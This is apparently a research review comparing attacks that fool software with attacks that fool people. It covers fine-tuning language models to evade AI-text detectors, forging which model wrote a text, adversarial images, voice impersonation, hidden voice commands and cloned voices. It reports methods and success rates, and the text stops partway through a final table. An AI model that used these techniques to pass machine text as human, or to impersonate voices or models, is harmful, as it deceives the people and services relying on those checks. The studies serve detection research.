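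### Text fitted to a detector

An attacker can also train a language model to write differently from the start. In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on preferences between texts to make their style more like human writing. Relatively few examples were enough to make several detectors much less accurate. The researchers attribute this to "linguistic shortcuts", stylistic features that the detectors had learned to rely on.

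A yearly contest called Voight-Kampff can be used to measure how well such attacks transfer. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) explains that one group of participants builds detectors and another tries to break them. The second group designs its attacks without access to those detectors.

Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, used a single surrogate, a detector modelled on one of the best from the previous year. They trained a small version of Llama, Meta's open language model, by rewarding it for text that the surrogate classified as human-written. Before training, 1 of 66 texts passed. After training, 39 passed with a single attempt, and 65 passed with up to ten attempts per text.

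In the contest, where lower scores are better, the same model came sixth with 0.320. The ten listed entries range from 0.144 to 0.926. A second version, which had got only 80% of its texts past the surrogate, came seventh with 0.338, so the first model's lead of 18 percentage points on the surrogate almost disappeared with other judges. Some of the attack's effect may well have transferred, but one can't tell how much without a contest score for the untrained model.

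The successful texts were also not especially human-like. They averaged 374 words instead of 551 and were easier to read, but they were more repetitive. Their vocabulary was also less varied, even though shorter texts normally score as more varied on the measure used. No human readers judged them, so it is unknown whether the texts that fooled the surrogate would also have fooled people.

In *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, Galat and Rizoiu (2026) report that their entries took the first five places in the contest. Before the contest, they tested attacks on four detectors, one trained on machine-written texts from earlier attacks and three trained only on the contest's 2025 data. The table shows how often the detectors classified texts by Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, as human-written.

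| Change in the writing | Detector trained on earlier attacks | Detectors trained on 2025 data only |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar register | 85% | 19% |
| Extreme simplification | 0% | 93% |
| Different narrative form | 65% | 97–100% |

The first two rows resemble the crossed pattern in the deception experiment, with each attack fooling one kind of judge and mostly failing on the other. The contrast looks sharper because these rows are the extremes of a larger set of attacks, but the reversal holds for most of the set. All of these judges are programs, so two detectors with different training data can differ as much as a person and a program do.

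The third attack fooled both kinds and supplied most of the winning entry. Galat and Rizoiu chose the entry's texts by their worst result across eight judges, so each text had to work on all of them. Some attacks on images similarly use several surrogates at once. The winning entry scored 0.144, against 0.320 for the model trained on one surrogate, but the number of surrogates may not explain the difference, since Claude Opus 4.7 is also a far more capable writer than a small Llama.

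Machine text passed as human most often when it looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. The detector trained on earlier attacks classified 0% of the texts that imitated the human examples in that data as human. It had seen many human and machine texts of that kind and could separate them. It had no such experience with unfamiliar text, which it happened to classify as human.

Galat and Rizoiu tried to fix this by adding about 1,000 genuine human passages in the unfamiliar register to the training data, but the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 80% to 85%. They tested only half of the obvious defence, though they present the result as its failure. A detector trained on the register only in human examples may learn that the register is human, so it would also need machine-written examples. Training on such examples had worked against the attack that won in 2025, whose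 success rate on Claude's texts fell from 99% against an ordinary detector to 2.5% against a retrained one.

The researchers used language models rather than people to check whether the texts sounded natural. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how human readers would react, since people might find an article in an unexpected literary style suspicious.

### Which model wrote it?

When the task is to identify which of several language models wrote a text, avoiding the correct label no longer guarantees getting a chosen one. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) argues that each model has an idiolect, or distinctive way of writing. If so, a customer who suspects that a service has substituted a cheaper model could look for evidence in the text.

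Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, studied how easily someone could fake the evidence of which model wrote a text. They had Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT summarise the same documents, so that the summaries would differ mainly in wording. Classifiers identified the right model 85.9% of the time. The researchers then trained a small model to rewrite one system's summaries to pass as another's. They used a surrogate classifier during training and never queried the four types of classifier that would judge the result.

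In one example, a GPT summary was rewritten to look like Gemini's, but the classifier attributed it to Grok. This rewrite would hide which model wrote the summary, but it would not pass off a cheap model's text as the work of a particular expensive one.

The rewrites received the chosen label 70.2% of the time for news and 60.8% on average across news, scientific papers, chat conversations and how-to articles. The best earlier rewriting method averaged 33.1% across the four. Rewrites that always escaped the true label and landed on one of the other three at random would receive the chosen label a third of the time. The earlier method's result could therefore occur without any targeting, whereas 60.8% is clear evidence of it.

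This is also far better than the 0–4% that Liu and colleagues found when they used a single surrogate to transfer chosen labels between image networks. But the tasks are very different, with three wrong labels here and 999 in the image experiment. The surrogate here had also trained on the same four models' summaries of different but similar documents, so it probably learned many of the same cues as the classifiers that judged the result.

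A classifier can be accurate on ordinary text and still be poor evidence against someone with a motive to mislead it. When Yuan and colleagues disguised summaries from an open model as the work of commercial models, the classifier assigned the label they had chosen 68.3% of the time. This result should worry a customer who suspects that a provider is passing off an open model as a commercial one.

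### Whether experts and detectors now use the same cues

The students of 2019 recognised GPT-2's text largely by its nonsense, while software relied on word frequencies. Russell and colleagues' experts mention vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, more than any other clue. Words such as "testament" and "crucial" point to a machine only because language models use them more often than people do. Heavy users of language models have apparently learned through exposure to notice the kind of cue that people missed in GPT-2's text. One expert noticed names that the models often use, and "Emily" or "Sarah" appears in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

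Pangram and the expert majority have nearly identical overall scores, but this is weak evidence that they rely on the same cues, because two judges who are each right 99% of the time must agree on at least 98% of texts. A better test is to weaken one cue and see which judges become less accurate. The humanised articles partly did this, because o1-pro was told to avoid typical machine vocabulary. The share of the experts' correct explanations that mention vocabulary fell from 57% to 42%, but four of the five experts still caught at least 87% of the articles, using clues such as sentence structure and quotations that all sound alike. Pangram's score fell by only ten percentage points, while Binoculars failed almost completely. On this test, Pangram performed more like the experts than like Binoculars.

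The cues that identify machine-written text also change with the model. GPT-2 used too many common words when sampling with top-k, which made its text detectable. Tommasel and Rodriguez's model got past its surrogate with language that was simpler and less varied than its normal output. Changing cues also mislead people. One expert had treated informality as a safe sign of human writing and made mistakes when o1-pro wrote informally. Another relied heavily on words that OpenAI's models overuse and did worse on Claude's articles, catching 80% of them and wrongly accusing 30% of the human writers in that batch.

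Experienced readers and detectors probably share more cues now than in 2019, mainly in vocabulary. The comparison is loose because the students had seen ten examples, while the experts worked with language models regularly. The articles the experts judged came from 2024 models, and the experts' word lists may already be out of date.

Experts and detectors that rely on the same cue can also make the same mistakes. When the experts mistook a human's writing for a machine's, they cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations, typically because the writer had used a word such as "delve". If a detector flags an article for the same word, an expert's agreement adds little evidence that a machine wrote it.

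## Altered images shown to networks and to people

People can learn to notice the words that a text detector counts, but they can't learn to see a photograph as a network receives it, as a list of about 150,000 numbers. Until 2018, researchers generally assumed that image attacks had no effect on people. Several groups have since tested altered images on both networks and people. They also changed the networks they used to build the attacks, hoping to bring them closer to human vision.

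### Pictures made only for networks

Some attacks on networks use patterns built from scratch, without a starting photograph. One example is an orange-yellow blob that a network labels "bagel". Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 48 such patterns, said that a machine had labelled each one, and asked which label it had chosen. The makers of the patterns had not considered human vision, so the attack was entirely mismatched to people.

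The first three rows of the table come from these experiments. The last two come from a critical reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020).

| Labels on offer | People chose the network's label | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The network's label and a random one | 74% | 50% |
| The network's first choice and its second | 62% | 50% |
| All 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
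| Ten of the patterns, with three random alternatives | 50% | 25% |
| The same ten, with three alternatives that also suit the pattern | 28.5% | 25% |

Zhou and Firestone instead emphasised that 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance would predict when choosing from all 48 labels. The figure was 90% when participants were simply asked "What is this?", so their agreement didn't depend on guessing what a machine would answer.

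Dujmović and colleagues point out that those high percentages required little agreement from each person. Anyone who matched the network on at least two of the 48 patterns counted as agreeing with it, and so did half of those who matched it once. By this method, 45% of blindfolded people would count as agreeing with the network. None of the 335 real participants matched it on even half of the patterns.

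The choice of alternative labels also matters a lot. One pattern contains a glowing orange curve, which the network classifies as a volcano. "Volcano" is a good guess if the other options are random objects, but not if they are a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People seem to use colour and shape to rule out bad labels and then guess.

Both sets of alternatives bias the result. Random ones make the network's label easy to find, while those Dujmović and colleagues chose by eye to fit the pattern push agreement towards chance. The row with the network's own second choice is a useful middle case, and agreement there was modest but real. It also varied greatly between patterns. A few, such as one labelled "chainlink fence", more or less depict the object, but for 21 of the 48, agreement was no better than chance. Dujmović and colleagues also made new patterns resembling television static,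 and people did no better than chance on any of them.

Zhou and Firestone have a good explanation of why the labels seem odd even when people can guess them. A cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. People can make that distinction, so someone who picks "bagel" for the blob has not mistaken it for a bagel. A network can't make it, because it has to give every picture one of its labels.

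Attacks that fool many networks are more likely to fool another network, so they might also be more likely to affect people. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with 20 patterns that had fooled at least nine of ten networks. When people could choose other labels that fit the patterns well, they chose the networks' label slightly less often than chance. The ten networks were apparently too similar to one another for their agreement to be much evidence of how people would respond.

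### A simulated eye and a very short look

Elsayed and colleagues started from photographs instead. They put a layer in front of each of their ten networks that keeps the centre of the picture sharp and blurs it more towards the edges. They based the blurring on measurements of macaque vision and on the distance between the viewer and the screen. The layer prevents the attack from depending on fine detail near the border, which a person looking at the centre wouldn't see.

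The attack could shift each pixel value by 32 on the scale from 0 to 255. The change is easy to see on a screen but doesn't hide the animal. Thirty-eight people saw such pictures for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of random black-and-white patterns. They then had to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

People might make more mistakes only because the attack lowers the picture's quality. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped pattern disturbs the picture by the same amount, but no longer lines up with the parts of the animal it was computed for. On two networks not used to build the attack, the upright pattern succeeded 57–89% of the time, while the flipped one changed the label of fewer than 1.5% of pictures.

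People also made more mistakes with the upright pattern than with the flipped one, but the difference was much smaller. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval) in the same experiment. Many of the 38 participants did the test with more than one pair of labels, which gave 91 sets of results. Accuracy was lower with the upright pattern in 61 of them.

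The flipped control can't rule out that the upright pattern causes more errors just by hiding important parts of the image. The upright pattern may happen to cover a cat's ears, for example, while the flipped one covers the carpet. So Elsayed and colleagues added a test in which every answer was wrong. They might alter a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog", with a slightly larger change, and show it to someone who could only answer "cat" or "dog". Hiding parts of an aeroplane gives nobody a reason to prefer "dog", yet people chose the label that the attack aimed for more than half the time, most clearly with spiders and snakes. This is better evidence than the flipped control that something specific carried over from the networks. The bias appeared in people's quick answers but was not significant in their slow ones.

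The display was short for two reasons. People make some mistakes even on unaltered pictures when they see them briefly, so a weak influence might change their answer. A brief look may also make human vision work more like the networks in question, in which information passes from input to label once. The brain also has many connections running sideways and backwards, but these need time to take effect.

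The altered pictures generally did not fool unhurried viewers. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the extra connections may make these viewers more robust. Alternatively, they may be just as vulnerable, but to attacks that networks without such connections can't find.

However, the evidence that the effect disappears when viewers have more time was limited to the pictures themselves and an email survey of 13 participants about one picture of a spider that hurried viewers had often taken for a snake. Five years later, Veerabadran and colleagues reported a version of the cat-and-dog test without a time limit. The 50 participants got 13.5% of the attacked pictures wrong, against 8.9% of the controls. This difference of 4.6 points is at the low end of the range for hurried viewers.

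Veerabadran and colleagues suspect that changes of this size hide part of the animal, which would explain the remaining errors even if the attack did not push people toward its target. The two tests also used different participants, so one can't calculate how much the extra time helped. But about 86% of answers were still right, and most of the altered cat images evidently still looked like cats.

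### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

Veerabadran and colleagues made the changes smaller to avoid hiding anything, limiting them to at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 on the same scale. They also removed the time limit and changed the question. In their most convincing experiment, people saw two versions of one picture, such as an omelette, side by side. An attack on six networks had altered one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials people had to say which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck.

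This design deals with several objections. Both versions show the same omelette, and the attacks on them had the same maximum size. Someone who always picked the more distorted picture would be right about cats only as often as they were wrong about trucks. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), two members of the team, add in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary.

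With a maximum change of 2, people picked the version aimed at the named category 52% of the time. A network that the attackers hadn't used picked it 85.3% of the time. Measured from the 50% expected by chance, the effect on people was about a seventeenth of the effect on the network. Sohl-Dickstein, another of the researchers, also gives a bias of two to three percentage points for changes of this size in a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*.

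The bias grew with the size of the change. Across all four sizes, people picked the targeted version about 56% of the time. If the average was 52% at the smallest size, it was a little over 57% across the other three. Two related experiments gave similar results. In one, both versions showed the same thing, for example a cat, and the attack had made one more cat-like and the other less cat-like by the networks' measure. The average bias was about 4 percentage points. In the other, the control was a mirror image of the attack, and the bias was about 6 points.

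With nearly 400 participants per experiment, even the 2-point bias is very unlikely to be chance. But the influence is weak and appears only because the original picture doesn't help answer the question. When people had to label a single altered picture, they made few mistakes even at size 16. The networks were also poor at predicting which pictures would sway people, with a picture-by-picture correlation of 0.13 to 0.29 between the human bias and that of an unused network.

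These experiments changed the view of what makes a good surrogate for a person. In 2018, the simulated eye seemed important, but the evidence was how a single cat picture looked with and without it. Veerabadran and colleagues found no reliable gain from it. They also compared two families of networks with equal training data and nearly equal accuracy. Convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbourhoods of pixels, were inspired by the visual system. Self-attention networks compare patches from all over the picture, which is not how the eye and visual cortex work.

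When each family's attacks had to compete with an attack towards another category, the two did about equally well. In a direct contest, however, people more often found the self-attention version closer to the target category. Self-attention networks rely somewhat more on shape and less on texture, as people do, and their changes tended to follow edges in the picture. It seems to matter more that a surrogate uses the same cues as people than that its parts resemble the brain's. (People may also just have preferred the picture whose changes were easier to make out, since the preference was correlated with the strength of the edges, though only weakly.)

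### Training the surrogate on attacks

In adversarial training, the developer makes the attacked inputs while the network is still learning. For every labelled photograph x, a short search finds the change δ, within a size limit, that increases the network's error the most. The developer then adjusts the network to reduce its error on the altered photograph, still treating the original label y as correct. Written out, the aim is to find the network settings that minimise the average, over all photographs, of

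max error(x + δ, y), where δ ranges over all changes within the limit.

People label the training images, and the limit on alterations is small enough that they would still give the altered images the same labels. Each round of training therefore makes the network less responsive to changes that people already ignore. Because attacks constantly alter the training images, the network can't use the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe, so it has to rely on larger and more visible ones. To change its classification, an attacker must then alter features that a person might use too.

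Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used each of four versions of the network ResNet50 to guide changes to photographs from nine categories, such as dogs, birds and crabs. One version had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training with size limits of 1, 3 and 10. The 119 participants saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine labels.

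The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. The main results are for a size of 30. Spread over 150,528 values, that is a typical shift of about 20 on the scale from 0 to 255. This is between the largest changes in the omelette experiments and those in the 2018 study, so the attack was not unusually large.

With changes guided by the network trained at limit 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the attack aimed for a particular wrong label, people gave that label 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. Changes of the same size guided by the ordinary network affected people's answers only weakly and did not steer them towards a chosen label. Blending in a real photograph of the chosen animal, within the same limit, also failed to steer answers towards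 that label.

The ordinary network's attack strongly disrupted a second ordinary network trained separately, so its weakness against people came from a poor fit with them rather than a general lack of strength. The main comparison didn't test ordinary networks on the changes guided by the adversarially trained network, so it's unclear whether those changes suit people specifically or would fool nearly any judge, human or machine. *Defense That Attacks* found that attacks built on adversarially trained networks transfer well to other networks, which suggests the changes would fool nearly any judge.

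The amount of adversarial training matters too. At limit 1, the network was a worse guide to human vision. At limit 10, it still worked, but its changes had less effect for their size. Moving more than 10% of answers to the chosen label took a change of length 11, compared with 9 at limit 3. Changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as much as they disrupted those of a second network with the same training. People may be less sensitive to such changes, or the changes may not point in quite the right direction for them.

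Gaziv and colleagues also varied the display time from 100 to 800 milliseconds, which made little difference. Limited viewing time therefore doesn't explain the result, at least over the length of an ordinary glance.

### Where robust networks and people part ways

Two studies support the idea that adversarial training brings networks closer to people. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) generated different images that a network treats as equivalent, and people recognised those from an adversarially trained network significantly better than those from an ordinary one. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used brain scans of regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes, and found brain-like directions of change in adversarially trained models but not in ordinary ones.

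Such a network may still draw the line between "dog" and "lion" in a different place from people. To test this, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four of the best adversarially trained networks and searched for pictures that two of them labelled differently, for instance one as a golden retriever and the other as a container ship. They searched among the outputs of an image generator rather than altering pixels directly, so the pictures contain object-like forms. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 of these pictures, with ten people judging each one.

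People mostly agreed with one another. A person's answer matched the majority answer of the other viewers about 86% of the time. On pictures designed to make it disagree with another network, each of the four networks matched people's answers 48.6–51.3% of the time, which is no better than chance.

This last result is weaker evidence against the networks than it sounds, because the average across the four networks had to be about 50%. On every picture the two networks give opposite answers, so a person who disagrees with one must agree with the other. An individual network could still have scored much higher. If one had placed its boundaries where people place theirs, people would have agreed with it on nearly all its pictures, and the other networks would have fallen below 50%. The informative finding is that no network stood out, even on pictures where all ten people agreed.

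Results are easier to interpret for networks that weren't used to make a picture. Seventeen other adversarially trained networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The networks agreed with one another 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. The more robust networks among the 17 did not match human answers more closely.

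Reznik and colleagues explain this by the scope of adversarial training, which teaches a network how to treat pictures very close to its training photographs but does not cover the vast space further out, where these pictures lie. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing how many dimensions a category has for a network and for a person. By this measure, even highly robust networks remain far from people, though the most robust ones show some signs of convergence for certain categories only.

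This is consistent with the 90% figure, because a surrogate that misplaces many boundaries can still be useful to an attacker if it gives the right direction in which to change an image. But the misplaced boundaries do limit what one can infer from a successful transfer, since an attack that works on both a network and a person may depend on the few things they have in common.

All of these comparisons are also uneven, because an attacker can search a particular network for weaknesses unique to it but cannot do the same with a particular person. Reznik and colleagues mention Kriegeskorte's suggestion that individual people may have visual weaknesses of their own, which stay hidden for this reason. If so, people look more robust than they are, because every attack on them so far has been developed on a substitute for the person.

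### Fooled, or shown a different picture?

Gaziv and colleagues count any answer other than the original photograph's label as an error. This assumes that the attack doesn't change the correct label, but for these images it is hard to say what the correct label is. If nine in ten people no longer call an altered photograph of a dog a dog, either the attack fooled them or the picture no longer shows a dog.

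The 2018 experiment's check, an unhurried look, works less well here because the disruption was about as strong at 800 milliseconds as at 100. If it lasted for a minute, calling everybody wrong would mean that the right label for a picture is one that hardly any viewer would give.

Another result from the same study suggests that the attack changes what a picture shows. Gaziv and colleagues ran the attack on pure random noise as well as on photographs, and people gave the chosen label 70% of the time for noise, compared with 60% for photographs of the nine kinds of animal. Noise shows nothing to begin with, so someone who answers "frog" has made no mistake, because the attack has produced something like a frog. The same procedure presumably also adds something like a frog to a photograph of a dog, rather than just creating the illusion of one.

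Pixel distance is a poor guide to what an image shows. Closing the two gaps in a handwritten 3 changes only a few pixels, but it produces an 8, and people who read it as an 8 are correct. Two photographs typically lie about 130 apart on the measure used, so a picture of a dog that has moved by 30 is still much closer to the original than to any ordinary photograph of a frog. That doesn't establish that it still shows only a dog.

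Gaziv and colleagues asked people which category best described the picture in front of them, and "frog" may well have been the right answer. A viewer who concluded that the camera had been pointed at a frog would be wrong, because it photographed a dog and no later change to the pixels can alter that. This is a better defence of the "fooled" reading, and a newspaper or a court would care about the photograph's origin, but the researchers did not ask about it.

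The same ambiguity affects how the network's answers are judged. If the altered picture really does show a frog now, then an adversarially trained network that labels it "frog" is correct too, and part of its apparent weakness against large attacks comes from counting correct answers as errors. The ordinary network's mistakes are still wrong by human standards, because people still see a dog in the pictures it mislabels.

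As a result, the image studies offer either an image whose content is clear or a large effect on people, but not both. In the omelette experiments, the picture clearly remained an omelette, and the effect was a few percentage points. Strictly, those people made no mistake, since neither omelette is a cat and the question has no right answer. The 2018 experiment is the clearest case of people getting something wrong. Their error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points on animals that most viewers could still name when unhurried. The 90% figure is far larger, but one can't confidently treat it as the rate at which people were fooled.

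Gaziv and colleagues' main claim still holds despite this objection. They call the changes "wormholes" because a small difference in pixels takes a viewer from one category to a very different one, which is surprising whether or not the new answer is a mistake. Their comparison of surrogates also holds, since changes of the same size had very different effects depending on which network had guided them. However, their results don't show how easily people can be deceived.

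The deception experiment doesn't have this problem, since an invented story is false even if every reader believes it. The film reviews in the text experiments are more like the photographs, because readers' judgment largely determines the right answer.

Altered images could also distort judgements that depend on facts outside the picture. Elsayed and colleagues and Veerabadran and colleagues both suggest that a politician's photograph could be altered to make him look more trustworthy. Whether he deserves trust does not depend on the photograph, so voters who thought better of him because of it would be misled, even if everyone agreed that he looked more honest in it. The experiments with people used images of animals, vegetables and everyday objects, and Veerabadran and colleagues leave open whether an attack can affect judgements of character. They add that a bias too weak to matter for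 one viewer could still matter across a population, since a program can alter any number of pictures.

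## Imitated and synthetic voices before listeners and software

Who spoke in a recording is a matter of fact, whereas what an altered photograph shows depends partly on its viewers. People easily confuse two factual questions about a recording: whether it comes from a particular speaker, and whether it comes from a human speaker at all.

| Recording presented as Anna's voice | Is it Anna? | Is it a real voice? |
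|---|---|---|
| Anna herself | Yes | Yes |
| An impersonator | No | Yes |
| A synthetic copy of Anna's voice | No | No |

Speaker-verification software, which some banks use to identify callers, checks whether a voice belongs to the person the caller claims to be. Synthetic-speech detectors check whether a machine generated the voice. A perfect detector would still let a human impersonator through, because his voice is real.

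### How software compares two voices

Vestman, Kinnunen and colleagues (2019), in *Voice Mimicry Attacks Assisted by Automatic Speaker Verification*, describe two typical verification programs. Each one cuts a recording into short frames and describes the spectrum of each frame (how the sound's energy is spread over low and high frequencies) with a few dozen numbers. It then condenses the whole recording into a single list of 400 or 512 numbers. To compare two recordings, it compares their lists and calculates

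score = log [ p(both recordings | same speaker) / p(both recordings | different speakers) ]

With natural logarithms, a score of 2 means the two recordings are about 7.4 times as probable if one person made both as if two people did. The program accepts a caller whose score is above a threshold. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but rejects more genuine callers. The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the threshold where the share of impostors accepted equals the share of genuine callers rejected.

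Listeners can also recognise a speaker by accent, rhythm, favourite phrases and manner. González Hautamäki, Kinnunen and colleagues (2013) write in *I-vectors meet imitators* that impersonators tend to exaggerate these traits, so it was unclear how programs that rely on the voice's spectrum would respond. Because an impersonator performs for people, the act is a mismatched attack when software is the judge.

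### Impersonators and people in disguise

The mismatch offered less protection than one might expect. *Automatic versus human speaker verification* (González Hautamäki, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2015) tested imitated Finnish speech on three programs. Imitation barely changed the oldest program's equal error rate, which went from 10.83% to 10.31%, but it raised the rates of the two newer programs from 6.80% to 13.76% and from 4.36% to 7.38%.

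These figures probably understate the effect, because the threshold is moved to suit the attack when a new equal error rate is calculated. The program that started at 6.80% would have to become strict enough to reject 13.76% of genuine callers before its two error rates were equal again. If the bank left the threshold where it was, more than 13.76% of the imitations would get through, assuming the genuine recordings were the same in both tests.

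Success also depended on who was being imitated. In *Voice impersonators can fool speaker recognition systems* (2017), two professional impersonators mimicked eight Finnish public figures and fooled both software and listeners, but only for some of the figures.

Hiding one's own identity seems much easier than taking on someone else's. Attacks on images show a similar difference between causing any error and causing a chosen one. González Hautamäki, Kinnunen and colleagues (2016) asked 60 Finnish speakers to disguise their age. For the men, one program's equal error rate rose sevenfold when they tried to sound old and elevenfold when they tried to sound young. The 2017 report adds that sounding like a child made listeners, as well as software, less accurate.

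### Using one program to choose a victim for another

Vestman and colleagues tested six Finns with no training in mimicry, four men and two women, and helped them by having a verification program choose targets. The program compared each imitator's natural voice with those of 7,365 celebrities and picked the closest, median and furthest matches, once among 44 Finnish celebrities and once among the rest. Each imitator also got two very famous targets, such as Leonardo DiCaprio or Hillary Clinton, regardless of vocal similarity.

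The imitators first read the target's sentences in their own voice. A few days later they listened to the target and read the sentences again, trying to copy the voice. A verification program with a different design and different training data then judged both versions. The imitators got no feedback from either program.

The second program also scored imitators highest against their closest targets and lowest against their furthest ones. But even the closest matches scored far below the celebrities' own recordings, and none of the six imitators would have passed as their target. So finding a similar voice helped, but not nearly enough with this number of celebrities to choose from. An earlier study by Lau and others, which Vestman and colleagues set out to repeat, had found a substantial rise in false acceptances for the closest targets. In that study, the same program chose the targets and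 judged the imitations.

The attempt to imitate was a different matter. The table shows how much it changed the score, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Target | Program that chose the targets | Program under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Closest | −9.7 ± 5.2 | −5.2 ± 3.9 |
| Median | +2.2 ± 4.3 | +9.2 ± 3.3 |
| Furthest | +5.9 ± 7.1 | +6.1 ± 4.3 |
| Very famous | −7.2 ± 4.3 | −0.5 ± 3.8 |

Imitators who already resembled their target did worse when they tried to sound like that person. Vestman and colleagues call the gains for the median and furthest targets statistically insignificant, but on the attacked program the intervals for both gains exclude zero. Those intervals may be too narrow, since all the recordings come from the same six people. The practical conclusion is the same either way, because the scores were very low to begin with.

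Measurements of the recordings help explain the failure. The imitators mostly matched their target's speaking rate but changed their pitch only modestly. Their vocal tract resonances, which shape the spectrum, moved closer to the target's in 14 of 24 cases, and then only slightly. The imitators could hear and control their speaking rate, but the programs made little or no use of it.

Human listeners responded to the imitations much as the software did, but Vestman and colleagues had expected them to work better on people. The study played 625 pairs of recordings to 225 online workers, who rated how similar the two speakers sounded. Closer targets got higher ratings than distant ones, and imitation did not raise the ratings on average, although it did for two of the men.

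This test was hard for the imitators because it used only Finnish targets, while the workers were English speakers. None of the 40 workers who gave their first language named Finnish. Someone who doesn't know Finnish will miss much of what makes a Finnish politician's way of talking recognisable, so an audience that grew up with these politicians could well have reacted differently.

### Commands that a phone understands and people don't

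Imitations sound like speech to both human and machine judges. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) instead distorted spoken commands so that a device would still carry them out but a bystander wouldn't understand them. In the first experiment, they treated Google's speech recognition as a black box and played the commands to two phones. Online workers tried to write down what they heard.

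| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, distorted | People, normal | People, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

Only the first command produced the intended result. The second became harder for both people and phones to understand. The third, "call 911", failed completely, because people understood it better than the phones did. Carlini and colleagues had listened to it and judged it unintelligible, but they already knew what it said, so their judgment was a poor guide to what a stranger would hear. They suggest that Americans may also readily recognise the phrase.

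In the second experiment, the researchers had white-box access to Sphinx, an open-source speech recogniser. Sphinx recognised 82 of 100 playings of a distorted command. Only one of 377 human transcriptions captured the meaning of such a command, compared with 74% for normal speech. When the researchers put a distorted phrase between two ordinary ones, only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it, apparently because most took it for noise.

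The gap between the two judges is about as large as one could measure, and the human result is solid because the workers could replay the sounds and earned a bonus for each correct answer. The machine result is narrower, since the 82% comes from one command, played in a quiet room from half a metre away to the recogniser it was built for. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) notes that such attacks often depended on a specific model and on particular microphones and loudspeakers. It reports attacks that avoid this dependence by exploiting signal processing common to many voice systems.

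### Cloned voices

A speech synthesiser can copy a voice from a short sample and make it say anything. Earlier synthesisers fooled the voice-verification programs of their day. Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues repeated one of these older attacks in *Hello, It's Me* (2021) and compared it with two newer synthesisers. The table gives the share of synthetic recordings that each program accepted as the real person, with ranges across groups of voices.

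| Synthesiser | Bob Spear (older program) | Microsoft Azure | Resemblyzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festvox (older) | 90–98% | 2–11% | 0% |
| AutoVC | not tested | 0–15% | 0–8% |
| SV2TTS | not tested | 22–30% | 51–100% |

Festvox shows that an attack can fail completely on a new judge. SV2TTS did best on Resemblyzer, and Wenger and colleagues suspect that this is because both learned to represent voices with the same training objective. Both systems also learned from the same recordings. If that is the reason, SV2TTS was unintentionally fitted to Resemblyzer. But AutoVC uses the same kind of voice encoder and almost always failed, so a shared objective can't be enough for an attack to succeed.

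Fourteen volunteers also tried synthetic copies of their own voices on the messaging app WeChat and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Nine got into their WeChat accounts at least once. Alexa responded to 62% of the commands as it would to the real voice. The Alexa result is weaker evidence that the copies were convincing, because in a few tests Alexa also gave access to a different person speaking naturally.

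Wenger and colleagues played pairs of recordings to 200 people and asked whether the same person was speaking. The last three columns show their answers.

| Pair | Yes | Not sure | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same unfamiliar person, both real | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| Unfamiliar person and synthetic copy | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| Famous person and synthetic copy | 4% | 16% | 80% |

The paper counts "not sure" as fooled and concludes that copies of unfamiliar voices fooled about half of the listeners. If "not sure" is not counted as fooled, the figure is 17%. The answers also don't show how many people noticed that a voice was synthetic, because someone who answered "no" may have thought it was a machine or just a different person. Familiarity helped listeners, which makes sense because the question was about identity, and someone who knows Michelle Obama's voice has more to compare the copy with.

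The same synthesiser did far better in conversation. Wenger and colleagues interviewed 14 computer science students by video call with the cameras off, and one of the two interviewers spoke only through synthetic recordings. All 14 students answered her questions, opened a website at her request and gave her their student number. In ten interviews, the other interviewer had excused her voice by saying she was ill. Wenger and colleagues write that only the four students who did not get this excuse found the voice odd, though elsewhere they report doubts from six. Nobody objected, and one student explained that commenting on the voice would have been insulting. People may not question whether a voice is real when they have no reason to, even if they would do well in a listening test.

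### Real or synthetic?

In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) had 1,768 people label recordings as real or fake in an online game. The fakes came from 138 systems, and a detector classified the same recordings.

| Accuracy | 2021 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners, synthetic speech | 72.9% | 71.2% |
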